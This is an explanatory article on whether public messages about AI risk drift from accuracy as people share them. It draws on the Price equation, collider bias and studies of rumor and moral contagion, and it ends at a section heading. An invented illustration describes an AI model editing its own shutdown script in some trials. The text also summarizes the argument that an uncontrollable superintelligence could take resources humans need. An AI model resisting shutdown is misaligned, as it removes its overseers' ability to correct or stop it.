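# Does what gets shared about AI risk drift away from what is accurate?

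## AI risk messages and what it means for them to be accurate

Claims about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) reach the public through news stories, social media posts, videos, books and paid advertising. Some concern harms that have already happened, such as hiring software that scores women lower. Others concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody can read more than a small fraction of these claims, so most people see the ones that others shared, a platform recommended or somebody paid to promote. Judging whether this filtering leaves the public with a less accurate picture requires first settling who is speaking and what "accurate" means.

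### Who is speaking

AI safety messaging is public communication warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. The case behind it runs in steps, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, put together from the writings of people who hold it. Companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best human minds at everything. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue its operators' goals. People could not stop a system that plans better than they do, and almost any goal it had would lead it to take energy and materials that humans need to live. (Two of the paper's four authors work at ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on this danger.)

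Speakers who accept the argument still give very different estimates of the probability of doom, which insiders call p(doom). Amadori and colleagues list Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, at above 95 percent and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent. They list the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 50 percent. But *VET*, a classification of public narratives about AI (Morris, 2026), reports that Hinton has given 10, 20 and 50 percent at various times, so anyone quoting him can choose among those figures.

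AI skeptic messaging comes from two groups who often disagree. One group doubts what AI can do. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the current method of training ever larger models on ever more data will never deliver what its developers promise, and he wants systems with explicit knowledge and logic instead. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and deny that any computer system can be intelligent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the milder view that AI is useful but will take decades to spread, as electricity did.

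The other group of skeptics stresses present harms. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) calls them "the reformers". People in this group, such as Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Umoja Noble, campaign against racist policing software, sexist résumé screening and the traumatic, badly paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. They complain that talk of extinction distracts regulators from these harms. Figures for AI's water consumption are also claims about present harms.

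Some speakers, including Bender and Hanna, belong to both groups, and Morris sees a conflict in calling AI both ineffective and harmful. Both can be true, since a bad résumé filter does harm because it is bad. But a skeptic who thinks models cannot do office work contradicts one who fears they will soon do most of it, and a mistake by the first is not evidence against the second.

AI industry messaging is communication funded by AI companies or their backers to promote the technology or resist regulation. Its themes are abundance, cured diseases and the danger of losing a race with China. By 2026, super PACs (American committees that can spend without limit on elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were calling safety advocates "doomers" who impede American progress, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes.

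These labels fit messages better than they fit people. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both written essays promising a golden age and signed a warning about extinction. Which groups agree also depends on the subject. Safety advocates and industry speakers agree that AI is enormously powerful and advancing fast. Industry speakers and most skeptics agree that extinction should not be the main worry, while safety advocates and skeptics agree that the industry plays down its risks.

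### From specialist forums to mass audiences

Until the early 2020s, the extinction argument appeared mostly in philosophy books and on specialist websites, especially LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. Its best-known image, a superintelligence that strips the planet to make paper clips, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an AI chatbot that anyone could try.

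In early 2023, Elon Musk, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI experiments, but the halt never happened. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined leading researchers in declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and again in 2023, before and after this surge in public interest. They note that entrepreneurs and journalists had begun using the term "AI" to draw attention to their own work.

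Funding shifted more slowly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. By 2026, safety groups were paying to reach mass audiences instead. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another safety nonprofit, has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

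### Three ways to be inaccurate

Shareability is how likely a message is to be passed on, clicked or recommended. Selection is the process by which some messages spread and others vanish, so that what most people see differs from what was first said. Neither definition depends on whether a message is true, so we need evidence to tell whether shareability and selection favor accurate messages or inaccurate ones.

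Accuracy means agreement with the facts, and for AI risk it has three parts. Fidelity is how closely a retold claim matches its source. Calibration is how well stated probabilities and forecasts match what later happens. Of the events a well-calibrated speaker calls 70 percent likely, about 70 percent occur. Proportion is whether a message presents a true fact at its real scale relative to comparable facts.

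An invented example shows how fidelity, proportion and calibration differ. A laboratory reports that its new model, when told to shut down, edited the shutdown script in 3 of 100 trials, and that last year's model did so in 12 of 100. One person posts that the new model "copied itself to another server in 3 of 100 trials". This is a failure of fidelity, because the post gives the right number but misreports what the model did. A second person posts that the model "blocked its own shutdown in 3 of 100 trials" and leaves out last year's 12. The post is true, but it fails on proportion because readers will mistake an improvement for an alarming new behavior. A third person reports both results correctly and adds that next year's model is 90 percent certain to do worse. If this person's 90 percent forecasts come true only half the time, the failure is one of calibration, and checking the post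 against the laboratory's report would not reveal it.

Calibration can only be judged across a series of forecasts, which makes it especially hard to assess for claims about the end of the world.

### Checking a forecast that nobody can score

A statistic about data centers can be checked today. A forecast of a 10 percent chance of human extinction this century can't be checked even when the century ends, because the forecast may still have been right if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to check it if humanity doesn't.

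In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI takeover with risks that can be estimated. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because they have records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, though nobody has seen one strike, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links small impacts to large ones. Forecasters of AI takeover have neither a record nor a theory, so they must rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, drawn from people with proven records of forecasting events such as elections and wars, put it at 0.38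 percent.

A long track record cannot settle who is right either, because in practice it would not reveal a habit of exaggerating remote risks. The essay gives the example of two forecasters of ordinary events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates every danger rarer than that, some of them enormously. Only one event in a hundred is that rare, and on those the error is less than a percentage point. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

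The same difficulty applies to confident reassurance. Amadori and colleagues list Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, at 0 percent, and he has no more of a record or a theory to support that figure than Yudkowsky has for 95 percent. The numbers are still useful, because a speaker who says 10 percent tells listeners more than one who speaks of "a real danger", and listeners can compare that figure with next year's. But nobody can show that the number is right or wrong, so a fair test of such a message has to look at what accompanies the number.

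One test of accuracy is whether the source supports the claim. The signers of the May 2023 statement gave no probability or date. Some may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, yet headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near, as Morris recounts. A post can accurately say that the heads of the AI companies ranked extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement doesn't support the claim that they expect extinction soon.

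Claims about what experts believe can also be checked, usually against a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. For the question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, from 1,321 respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that three of four wordings of the question produced medians of about 5 percent, and the other produced 10. Roughly 40 percent of respondents saw a greater than 10 percent chance of catastrophe, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). So "half of researchers say 5 percent or more", "the average researcher says 16 percent" and "four in ten say over 10 percent" are all defensible, though some will spread more easily than others. "Most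 AI researchers expect extinction" and "no serious researcher worries about it" are both false. Dropping the word "disempowerment" also changes the claim, because the question covered more than extinction.

The survey has weaknesses. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined because he thought the questions took the doomers' perspective for granted. The results also depend on which experts are asked. In *Why do Experts Disagree*, the people least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, which could be because learning about the subject makes people worry or because worried people are more likely to learn about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support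 for claims of *imminent* danger to the species. That is compatible with the survey's median of 5 percent, because AI Impacts set no deadline in the question. Even a survey without these problems would show only that experts hold a view, not that the view is correct.

A third check is how accurate the speaker's nearer-term forecasts were, since many can now be compared with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, AI researchers did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.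 In September OpenAI published a solution that its AI had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

Some forecasts have been accurate. In another survey, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test (40 percent against an actual 40.7), but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. How accurate a forecast looks also depends on how it is graded. Todd estimates that AI has advanced at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that on one measure of coding ability, progress was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast speed. The lower figure came from the originally published graph, which contained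 an error.

On present evidence, a good record on such questions is hardly any guide to whether someone is right about extinction. With 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament resolved, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and AI experts had given 8.6 percent. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. A speaker who keeps underrating AI is somewhat less trustworthy on what AI will do next year. But foreseeing the speed of progress means being right about only one step of the extinction argument, and the step about losing control remains untested.

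### The question

The question is whether the messages people see about AI risk are less accurate than the messages people produce. They can be, even if most speakers are careful. If nine accurate posts get 1,000 views each and one inaccurate post gets 91,000, then 90% of the posts are accurate, but they get only 9% of the views. Selection can also have the opposite effect. If the accurate posts got 91,000 views each and the inaccurate one got 1,000, what people saw would be more accurate than what people produced.

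Asking whether messages about AI risk drift away from what is accurate differs from asking whether alarming messages are false, because a dramatic claim can be more accurate than a sober one. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthroughs that AI made the following year. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but it proved accurate even though it was the more sensational of the two claims.

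## How sharing can lower accuracy when nobody lies

Even if every writer is honest and every reader shares in good faith, people may share less accurate claims more often, or claims may lose accuracy as people retell them. An equation from evolutionary biology separates these two effects and puts both on the same scale.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who later turned to evolutionary theory, derived the equation to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. It compares a set of "parents" with their "offspring", and as Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains, neither has to be alive. Here the parents are claims about AI risk as their authors first made them, and the offspring are the copies that people share:

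$$\Delta \bar{a} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta a)}{\bar{w}}$$

- $a$ is the accuracy of a claim, scored from 0 to 1.
- $w$ is the number of times people share the claim, and $\bar{w}$ is the mean number of shares per claim.
- $\Delta a$ is how much a claim's accuracy changes between the original and its shared copies.
- $\Delta \bar{a}$ is the mean accuracy of all the shared copies minus the mean accuracy of the originals.
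- $\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)$ is the covariance of shares and accuracy: the mean of $w \times a$ minus the product of the two means. It is positive if more accurate claims tend to get more shares and negative if they tend to get fewer.
- $\mathrm{E}$ means the average over all the original claims.

The covariance term measures selection among claims. The other term measures change during retelling, and claims with many shares count for more in it.

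The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing. Gardner recounts that critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, and replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. For AI risk, the equation identifies the two things a researcher would have to measure.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 claims. Fifty are careful, with an accuracy of 0.9, and 50 are loose, with an accuracy of 0.5, so the mean accuracy is 0.70. Ten of the careful claims and 30 of the loose ones are striking. People share each striking claim four times and each of the other 60 claims once. They don't prefer false claims, and they don't know which claims are loose.

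The careful claims get 10 × 4 + 40 × 1 = 80 shares, and the loose ones get 30 × 4 + 20 × 1 = 140. The mean accuracy of the 220 shared copies is (80 × 0.9 + 140 × 0.5) / 220, or about 0.645. The equation gives the same answer. The mean of $w \times a$ is 1.42 and the product of the means is 2.2 × 0.70 = 1.54, so the covariance is −0.12. Dividing by 2.2 gives a fall of about 0.055, from 0.70 to about 0.645.

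Now suppose that each striking claim also loses 0.05 in accuracy when people retell it, perhaps because they leave out a "may" or a "some". This affects 160 of the 220 copies and lowers the mean by another 0.036, to about 0.61.

The result depends on which claims are striking. In every row below, people share a striking claim four times and a plain one once.

| Striking claims | Mean accuracy after sharing | After sharing and retelling |
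|---|---|---|
| 10 careful, 30 loose | 0.645 | 0.609 |
| 20 careful, 20 loose | 0.700 | 0.664 |
| 30 careful, 10 loose | 0.755 | 0.718 |

If striking claims are evenly split between careful and careless ones, sharing them more often has no effect on accuracy, and if most of them are careful, it raises accuracy. Evidence that striking claims spread further therefore doesn't show that sharing lowers accuracy. Researchers can find out whether accurate claims are shared more or less than inaccurate ones only by measuring what people share.

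The size of the effect also depends on how much the claims differ in accuracy. If the loose claims had an accuracy of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the sharing in the top row would lower mean accuracy by only 0.014.

### Telling selection from retelling

In the bottom row, selection raises mean accuracy more than retelling lowers it. But if retelling lowered each striking claim's accuracy by 0.10, the mean would end at 0.68, below where it started, even though people had favored the accurate claims.

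Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated a case like this with songs. Each of 1,000 singers learned from five singers of the previous generation, over 20 generations. Songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation, and the three graphs look almost identical. In the first version, learners preferred simple songs, so the change came from selection. In the second, learners picked their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious, so songs became simpler without selection. In the third, learners preferred the singers with the most complex songs but forgot so much that songs still became simpler.

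So if public claims about AI became cruder over time, the trend alone would not show whether sharing or retelling was responsible. The right fix depends on the cause, because changing what a platform recommends does nothing about errors people introduce when they summarize.

Nettle suspects that retelling generally shapes culture more than selection does. Cells copy DNA without regard to what it codes for, whereas people rebuild a story from memory and for their own purposes. In experiments where each participant passes a story to exactly one other person, selection is impossible, yet the stories still change a great deal.

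### Emotional selection

Strong emotion could make a claim striking whether or not it is accurate. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, tested this on urban legends, which people tell as true. They proposed that stories survive partly through "emotional selection", in which people pass on stories that provoke an emotion most listeners will share. They chose to study disgust because it is hard to see why anyone would want to spread it.

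In their first study, 63 students rated 112 legends. With other qualities of the stories held constant, they were more willing to pass on a legend if they found it plausible (a coefficient of 0.34) or disgusting (0.27). A moral or a practical lesson made no difference.

The researchers then rewrote 12 legends in mild, medium and strong versions and gave them to another 42 students. In the mild version of one, a man smells something odd in his soda and spots a dead rat before drinking. In the medium version he drinks the soda, and in the strong one he also swallows pieces of the rat. On a seven-point scale, students were 0.71 points more willing to pass on the strong versions than the mild ones, but they were no more willing to pass on the medium versions than the mild ones.

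Students also rated the strong versions the least plausible. Plausibility by itself made them more willing to share, but the strong versions gained more from disgust than they lost from being less plausible. The covariance in the Price equation reflects the whole association between sharing and accuracy, including the effects of whatever else comes with inaccuracy. An audience can therefore prefer accurate claims, other things being equal, and still share the less accurate ones more.

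Outside the laboratory, Heath and colleagues took 76 disgusting legends and counted how many of ten websites listed each one. Each additional disgusting element in a legend, such as contact with rats, raised the chance of a listing on one more site by about 20 percent.

This evidence is only suggestive for AI risk. The students reported what they would share, and a listing on a legend website is only a rough sign of how widely a story has spread. What readers find plausible may also differ from what is true. Finally, a warning of extinction or an exposé of corporate hype is more likely to provoke fear or anger than disgust.

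For anger, Heath and colleagues cite historical evidence rather than experiments. During the Detroit race riots of 1943, a rumor spread among black residents that white sailors had thrown a black baby off a bridge. Nearly the same story spread among white residents, but in their version black people had thrown a white baby off the bridge.

Emotion can affect how people retell stories as well as which stories they choose. Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, divided the spread of a legend into choosing to hear it, remembering it and choosing to pass it on. Nettle reports that their participants chose to read the more disgusting stories and also made stories more disgusting when retelling them. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) review five influences on the spread of stories, including emotion, information about survival and agreement with stereotypes.

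### Why viral claims are a misleading sample

If drama and accuracy both help a claim spread, dramatic claims will seem less accurate than plain ones among those that go viral, even if drama and accuracy are unrelated in the full pool. Take another 100 claims, half of them dramatic and half accurate, with 25 in each of the four combinations. A claim goes viral if it is dramatic, accurate or both, so 75 do. The 25 plain claims among them are all accurate, since a plain claim goes viral only if it is accurate. Of the 50 dramatic ones, only 25 are accurate. Anyone who looks only at viral claims will conclude that dramatic claims are less likely to be accurate, but in the full pool half of the dramatic claims and half of the plain ones are accurate.

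Statisticians call this a collider effect because two causes "collide" in one outcome. In this example it appears even though selection raised accuracy from 50 percent among all claims to 67 percent among viral ones.

McElreath, in *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, uses the effect to explain why the most newsworthy science often seems the least trustworthy. This pattern can arise simply because reviewers care about both qualities when they choose which studies to fund or publish. An online code version of the text gives 200 imaginary grant proposals random, unrelated scores for newsworthiness and trustworthiness, then funds the 10 percent with the highest totals. Among the funded proposals, the correlation between the two scores is −0.77, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation.

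The effect arises only if accuracy, or something that accompanies it, helps a claim spread. If drama alone mattered, viral claims would be as accurate as the rest of this pool. The legend studies found that plausibility also helps, so the effect could occur with claims about AI risk. A fact-checker's collection of viral errors can show that those claims are wrong. But a researcher also needs claims that hardly anyone shared to learn whether dramatic claims are more often wrong, or whether sharing selects for or against accuracy.

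### True reports that mislead together

Checking the accuracy of claims one at a time can miss that some kinds of events are overrepresented. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) presents a computer model in which events vary in size around an average, as hurricane seasons do. Reporters describe events truthfully but skip any that are close to what society regards as normal. Readers are unbiased but treat the reports as a representative sample of events.

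Suppose that society is right about what is normal and that reporters skip every event within one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of it. They then report about a third of events, and readers come to believe that events vary about 1.6 times as much as they really do. If society is wrong about what is normal, readers also misjudge the average, and their existing beliefs affect which events count as extreme enough to report. An AI laboratory's test results could mislead in the same way if reporters covered only the most alarming and the most reassuring ones. Every report would have perfect fidelity, so a Price equation that measured only fidelity would show no loss.

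Mohseni and colleagues also tested the journalistic habit of giving two sides equal attention. It pulls readers' estimates back toward what society regards as normal. That partly corrects for exaggeration, but it makes readers' beliefs less accurate when nobody exaggerates and society is mistaken about what is normal.

### Speakers who adapt and audiences who push back

The worked example follows a fixed set of claims through one round of sharing, but real speakers learn from each round. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found that people's posting in four large online datasets followed the pattern of learning from rewards. In an experiment, changing how often people received rewards changed how quickly they posted again. If loose, striking claims earn the most shares, speakers may write more of them, and the next pool will start below 0.70. The Price equation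 cannot forecast this because it describes only a round that has already happened.

Counting shares is also a crude way to measure a claim's success. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which applies the equation to how groups manage resources, notes that researchers have many conflicting definitions of cultural fitness, the counterpart of $w$. Nettle gives the example of populist policies that appeal on first hearing but collapse under sustained argument. Such an idea does well if we count first shares and badly if we count the people who still hold it a year later. People also revise claims in conversation with each other, so a claim may have no single parent.

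Audiences can also punish error. Ghezae, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth*, surveyed 3,038 people about political headlines. Participants expected more approval for sharing true headlines than false ones, even when the headlines favored their own party. In more than 26,000 tweets, true headlines also drew more likes per retweet. Likes per retweet measure approval rather than reach, so a false headline could get fewer of them and still spread further. The fifth of participants most inclined to share false headlines expected more approval for headlines they believed, but no more for true headlines than for false ones.

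Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, let both sides adapt. Producers choose whether to spend effort on quality, and they earn the same amount per view either way. Readers choose whether to pay a cost, in time and trouble, to seek out the good items. Careful work disappears, however well views pay, whenever

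$$m\sigma(1-\sigma)(b_H-b_L) < c_A$$

Here $m$ is the number of items, $\sigma$ is the fraction of them a reader has time for, $b_H-b_L$ is how much more a reader gains from a good item than from a poor one, and $c_A$ is the cost of being selective. With 20 items, time for half of them and an extra gain of 1 from a good item, the left side is 5, so a cost of 10 is too high and quality collapses.

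A few selective readers can support a great deal of careful work if being selective takes little enough effort. In the paper's illustration, with a gain of 3 and a cost of 2, about 93 percent of producers are careful by the formulas, and only about 4 percent of the audience is selective. This assumes that selective readers always recognize quality once they have made the effort. For AI risk, that assumption is reasonable for a data-center statistic or a summary of a published survey, which a reader can check against the source. Readers can't check a probability of extinction that way, so selective readers give forecasters much less reason to be careful.

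## What people choose to pass on

In the worked example, people shared every striking claim four times and every plain one once. Real decisions involve more steps. Someone scrolling past a post about AI has to notice it, feel something about it, perhaps ask whether it is true, and think about who will see it if they share it. Researchers have studied each of these steps using tweets, newspaper articles and invented stories. None of these studies specifically sampled claims about AI risk, so their results apply to it only by analogy, and some of the analogies are weak.

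### True and false stories on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of what people choose to share, followed about 126,000 cascades on Twitter (now X) from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is the chain of shares that starts from one original post, so if ten people independently tweet the same rumor, they start ten cascades. The cascades included more than 4.5 million tweets by about 3 million people.

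To find the cascades, the researchers collected replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, such as Snopes and PolitiFact. They traced each reply to the tweet it answered, then searched Twitter's archive for other tweets with the same text, picture or link. They used the fact-checkers' verdicts to classify each rumor as true, false or mixed. Any two sites agreed on at least 95 percent of the rumors both had checked. The final collection had 2,448 rumors, of which 1,699 were false, 490 true and 259 mixed.

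False rumors, especially political ones, spread further and faster than true ones. The largest false cascade involved 46,895 users and the largest true one 1,649. True rumors took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. People who spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average, so large followings don't explain the difference. Automated accounts sped up true and false rumors about equally, so they don't explain it either. Falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted after controlling for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status.

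The 70 percent figure comes from a logistic regression, so it describes a rise in odds, and the rise in probability is smaller. Most of these tweets were never retweeted. Counts in the paper's supplement imply that about 39 percent of false cascades and 25 percent of true ones got at least one retweet. The gap between the shares of false and true cascades that reach a given size is never wider than these 13 or 14 points, so a large part of falsehood's advantage lay in getting the first retweet.

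Studies elsewhere found similar patterns. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content in Chilean Twitter data took two hours to reach 3,000 users, while true content took six. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that fake news on Weibo, a Chinese platform, passed through longer chains of people than true news did.

### Stories that somebody disputed

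Fact-checkers had checked every story in the main Twitter sample. Nobody fact-checks an ordinary report that a company has released a new model, so the "true" group consists of claims that somebody doubted and that turned out to be right. To address this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students investigate another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered. The results were nearly identical, but the students worked from tweets that a rumor-detection program had picked out, so this sample also left out most undisputed news. The study is evidence about true and false *rumors*, but gives little indication of whether falsehoods spread more than accurate reporting in general.

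An earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook found that true rumors got more shares on average than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues mention it in a note and give reasons to discount it, including that it had a smaller sample and predates the rise in false news after 2013. These are fair points, but they don't rule out a difference between Facebook and Twitter.

The original Twitter paper reported that false cascades were larger than true ones and had a different shape, with longer chains from person to person. But large cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they are about, so Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared cascades of the same size. They concluded that true and false news probably spread by very similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "infectiousness", meaning how readily each person who sees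 a story passes it on. For videos, images and petitions, differences in shape remained after matching. The reanalysis does not change the finding that people retweeted falsehoods more, but it removes the suggestion that falsehood spreads in a special way.

The shapes of cascades are also partly guesswork. Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, even when the person retweeting saw it through somebody else, so researchers have to infer the path from who follows whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that larger cascades leave more room for error.

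### Noticing what is new

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that falsehoods did well because they were novel. They sampled about 25,000 tweets that about 5,000 users had been exposed to in the 60 days before they spread a rumor. They used a statistical model to describe each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, then measured how much each rumor's mixture differed from that of the earlier tweets. False rumors were more novel than true ones on all three of their measures. The differences were 0.42 to 0.46 on a scale where 0 means true and false rumors have identical distributions and 1 means the distributions don't overlap.

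The researchers say they cannot claim that novelty causes retweets. Their measure also captures how new a tweet's subject is to a reader, rather than how new its content is, so a startling false claim about AI would count as fairly familiar to someone who reads about AI every day.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people prefer to share novel stories. In *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions* (2018), participants preferred to pass on stories they had modified themselves, which made those stories unique. They may also have just liked their own work. Either preference gives people a reason to change a claim before they pass it on.

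Novelty lowers the accuracy of what people share only where false claims are more novel than true ones, as they were among these rumors. The same is true of any striking quality. False claims may often be more novel, since someone who invents a claim can make it as surprising as they like.

### Feeling: anger, awe and sadness

Arousal is how strongly an emotion activates a person. It is high in anger, fear and awe and low in sadness and contentment. Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, proposed that arousal drives sharing because it makes people more ready to act, and sharing is an action.

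"What Makes Online Content Viral?" tracked all 6,956 articles that appeared on the home page of The New York Times over three months in 2008, about 20 percent of which made the paper's most-emailed list. Human raters scored a random 2,566 of them for how much anger, anxiety, awe and sadness each evoked. The table shows how much an article's probability of making the list changed when it scored one standard deviation above average on each quality.

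| Quality of the article | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical usefulness | +30% |
| Interest | +25% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Surprise | +14% |
| Positive tone | +13% |
| Sadness | −16% |

These estimates control for where an article appeared on the page and for how long. Anger increased sharing as much as almost three extra hours as the lead story did. Positive articles were shared more than negative ones overall, which contradicts the common belief that bad news always spreads best. Usefulness had as large an effect as awe. Disgust, which helped urban legends spread, had no detectable effect, perhaps because The New York Times publishes few disgusting stories.

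The researchers then ran small experiments. In one, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. In one version, the baggage handlers were careless and the airline refused to pay, while in a milder version it offered to help with the cost. On a seven-point scale, readers of the angrier version rated their likelihood of sharing the story at 5.71, compared with 3.37 for readers of the milder one. They also reported more arousal, which statistically accounted for the effect. The gap is very large, but it comes from one story and a few dozen people who only said what they would do. The articles also date from the months of a financial crash and a presidential election, when readers had unusual reasons to be angry about Wall Street bonuses.

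The Twitter data do not fit well with arousal as the explanation for why falsehoods spread, because the emotions typical of false rumors were not the ones associated with wider spread. Vosoughi and colleagues counted emotional words in people's replies and found more surprise and disgust in answers to false rumors, and more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust in answers to true ones. Most of these differences were small. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) reanalyzed the same cascades in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* and found more language of fear, disgust and surprise with false rumors than with true ones. Yet among false rumors, language of anger, anticipation and trust was associated with wider spread, while language of fear, disgust and surprise was more weakly associated with narrower spread. Positive wording also went with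 wider spread for false rumors, and negative wording with wider spread for true ones. Both studies measured the words people used, which may differ from what readers felt.

### Moral language and the letters X, Y and Z

In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that carry both emotion and moral judgment, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Each such word in a tweet was associated with roughly 20 percent more retweets, a pattern they named "moral contagion".

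Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the original finding that tweets with more moral-emotional words are shared more, then tested it on six other collections of tweets. Without control variables, the effect appeared in two of the six, those about COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. With controls, the COVID-19 effect disappeared. They also tested an absurd rival theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of those letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did.

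In a huge, messy dataset, almost any feature of a message will correlate with sharing, including the letters, which nobody thinks cause anything. Analysts also have many defensible ways to choose control variables and handle the few posts that go extremely viral.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. In a preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages, they found that each moral-emotional word went with 15 percent more sharing. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12 percent, with a plausible range of 6 to 19. FORRT's replication database gives 13 percent in its entry *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. At 12 percent per word, three such words would go with about 40 percent more sharing if the effects multiply, as the statistical model assumes.

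This makes it hard to dismiss the correlation as a fluke of three topics, but it doesn't show whether the words cause the sharing, because a spurious correlation can replicate too. Experiments are better evidence of causation. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) conclude from theirs that moral-emotional language makes people more willing to share, though the experiments measured intentions rather than actual sharing.

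Counting words from a list is a crude way to detect moral content, so *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), an unfinished project, used a language model instead. Moral content was associated with more retweets in seven of the nine collections of tweets from the two earlier studies, and with more than three times as many in some of them. These large figures deserve caution, because the model was only slightly more accurate than the word lists, which does not readily explain so large an increase in the effect. The model matched human judgments of whether a tweet was moral at all 72 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 70 percent for the word lists.

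None of these studies scored the accuracy of the tweets. A post accusing an AI company of betraying the public may be right or wrong, and moral contagion would help it spread either way.

### Believing and repeating threats

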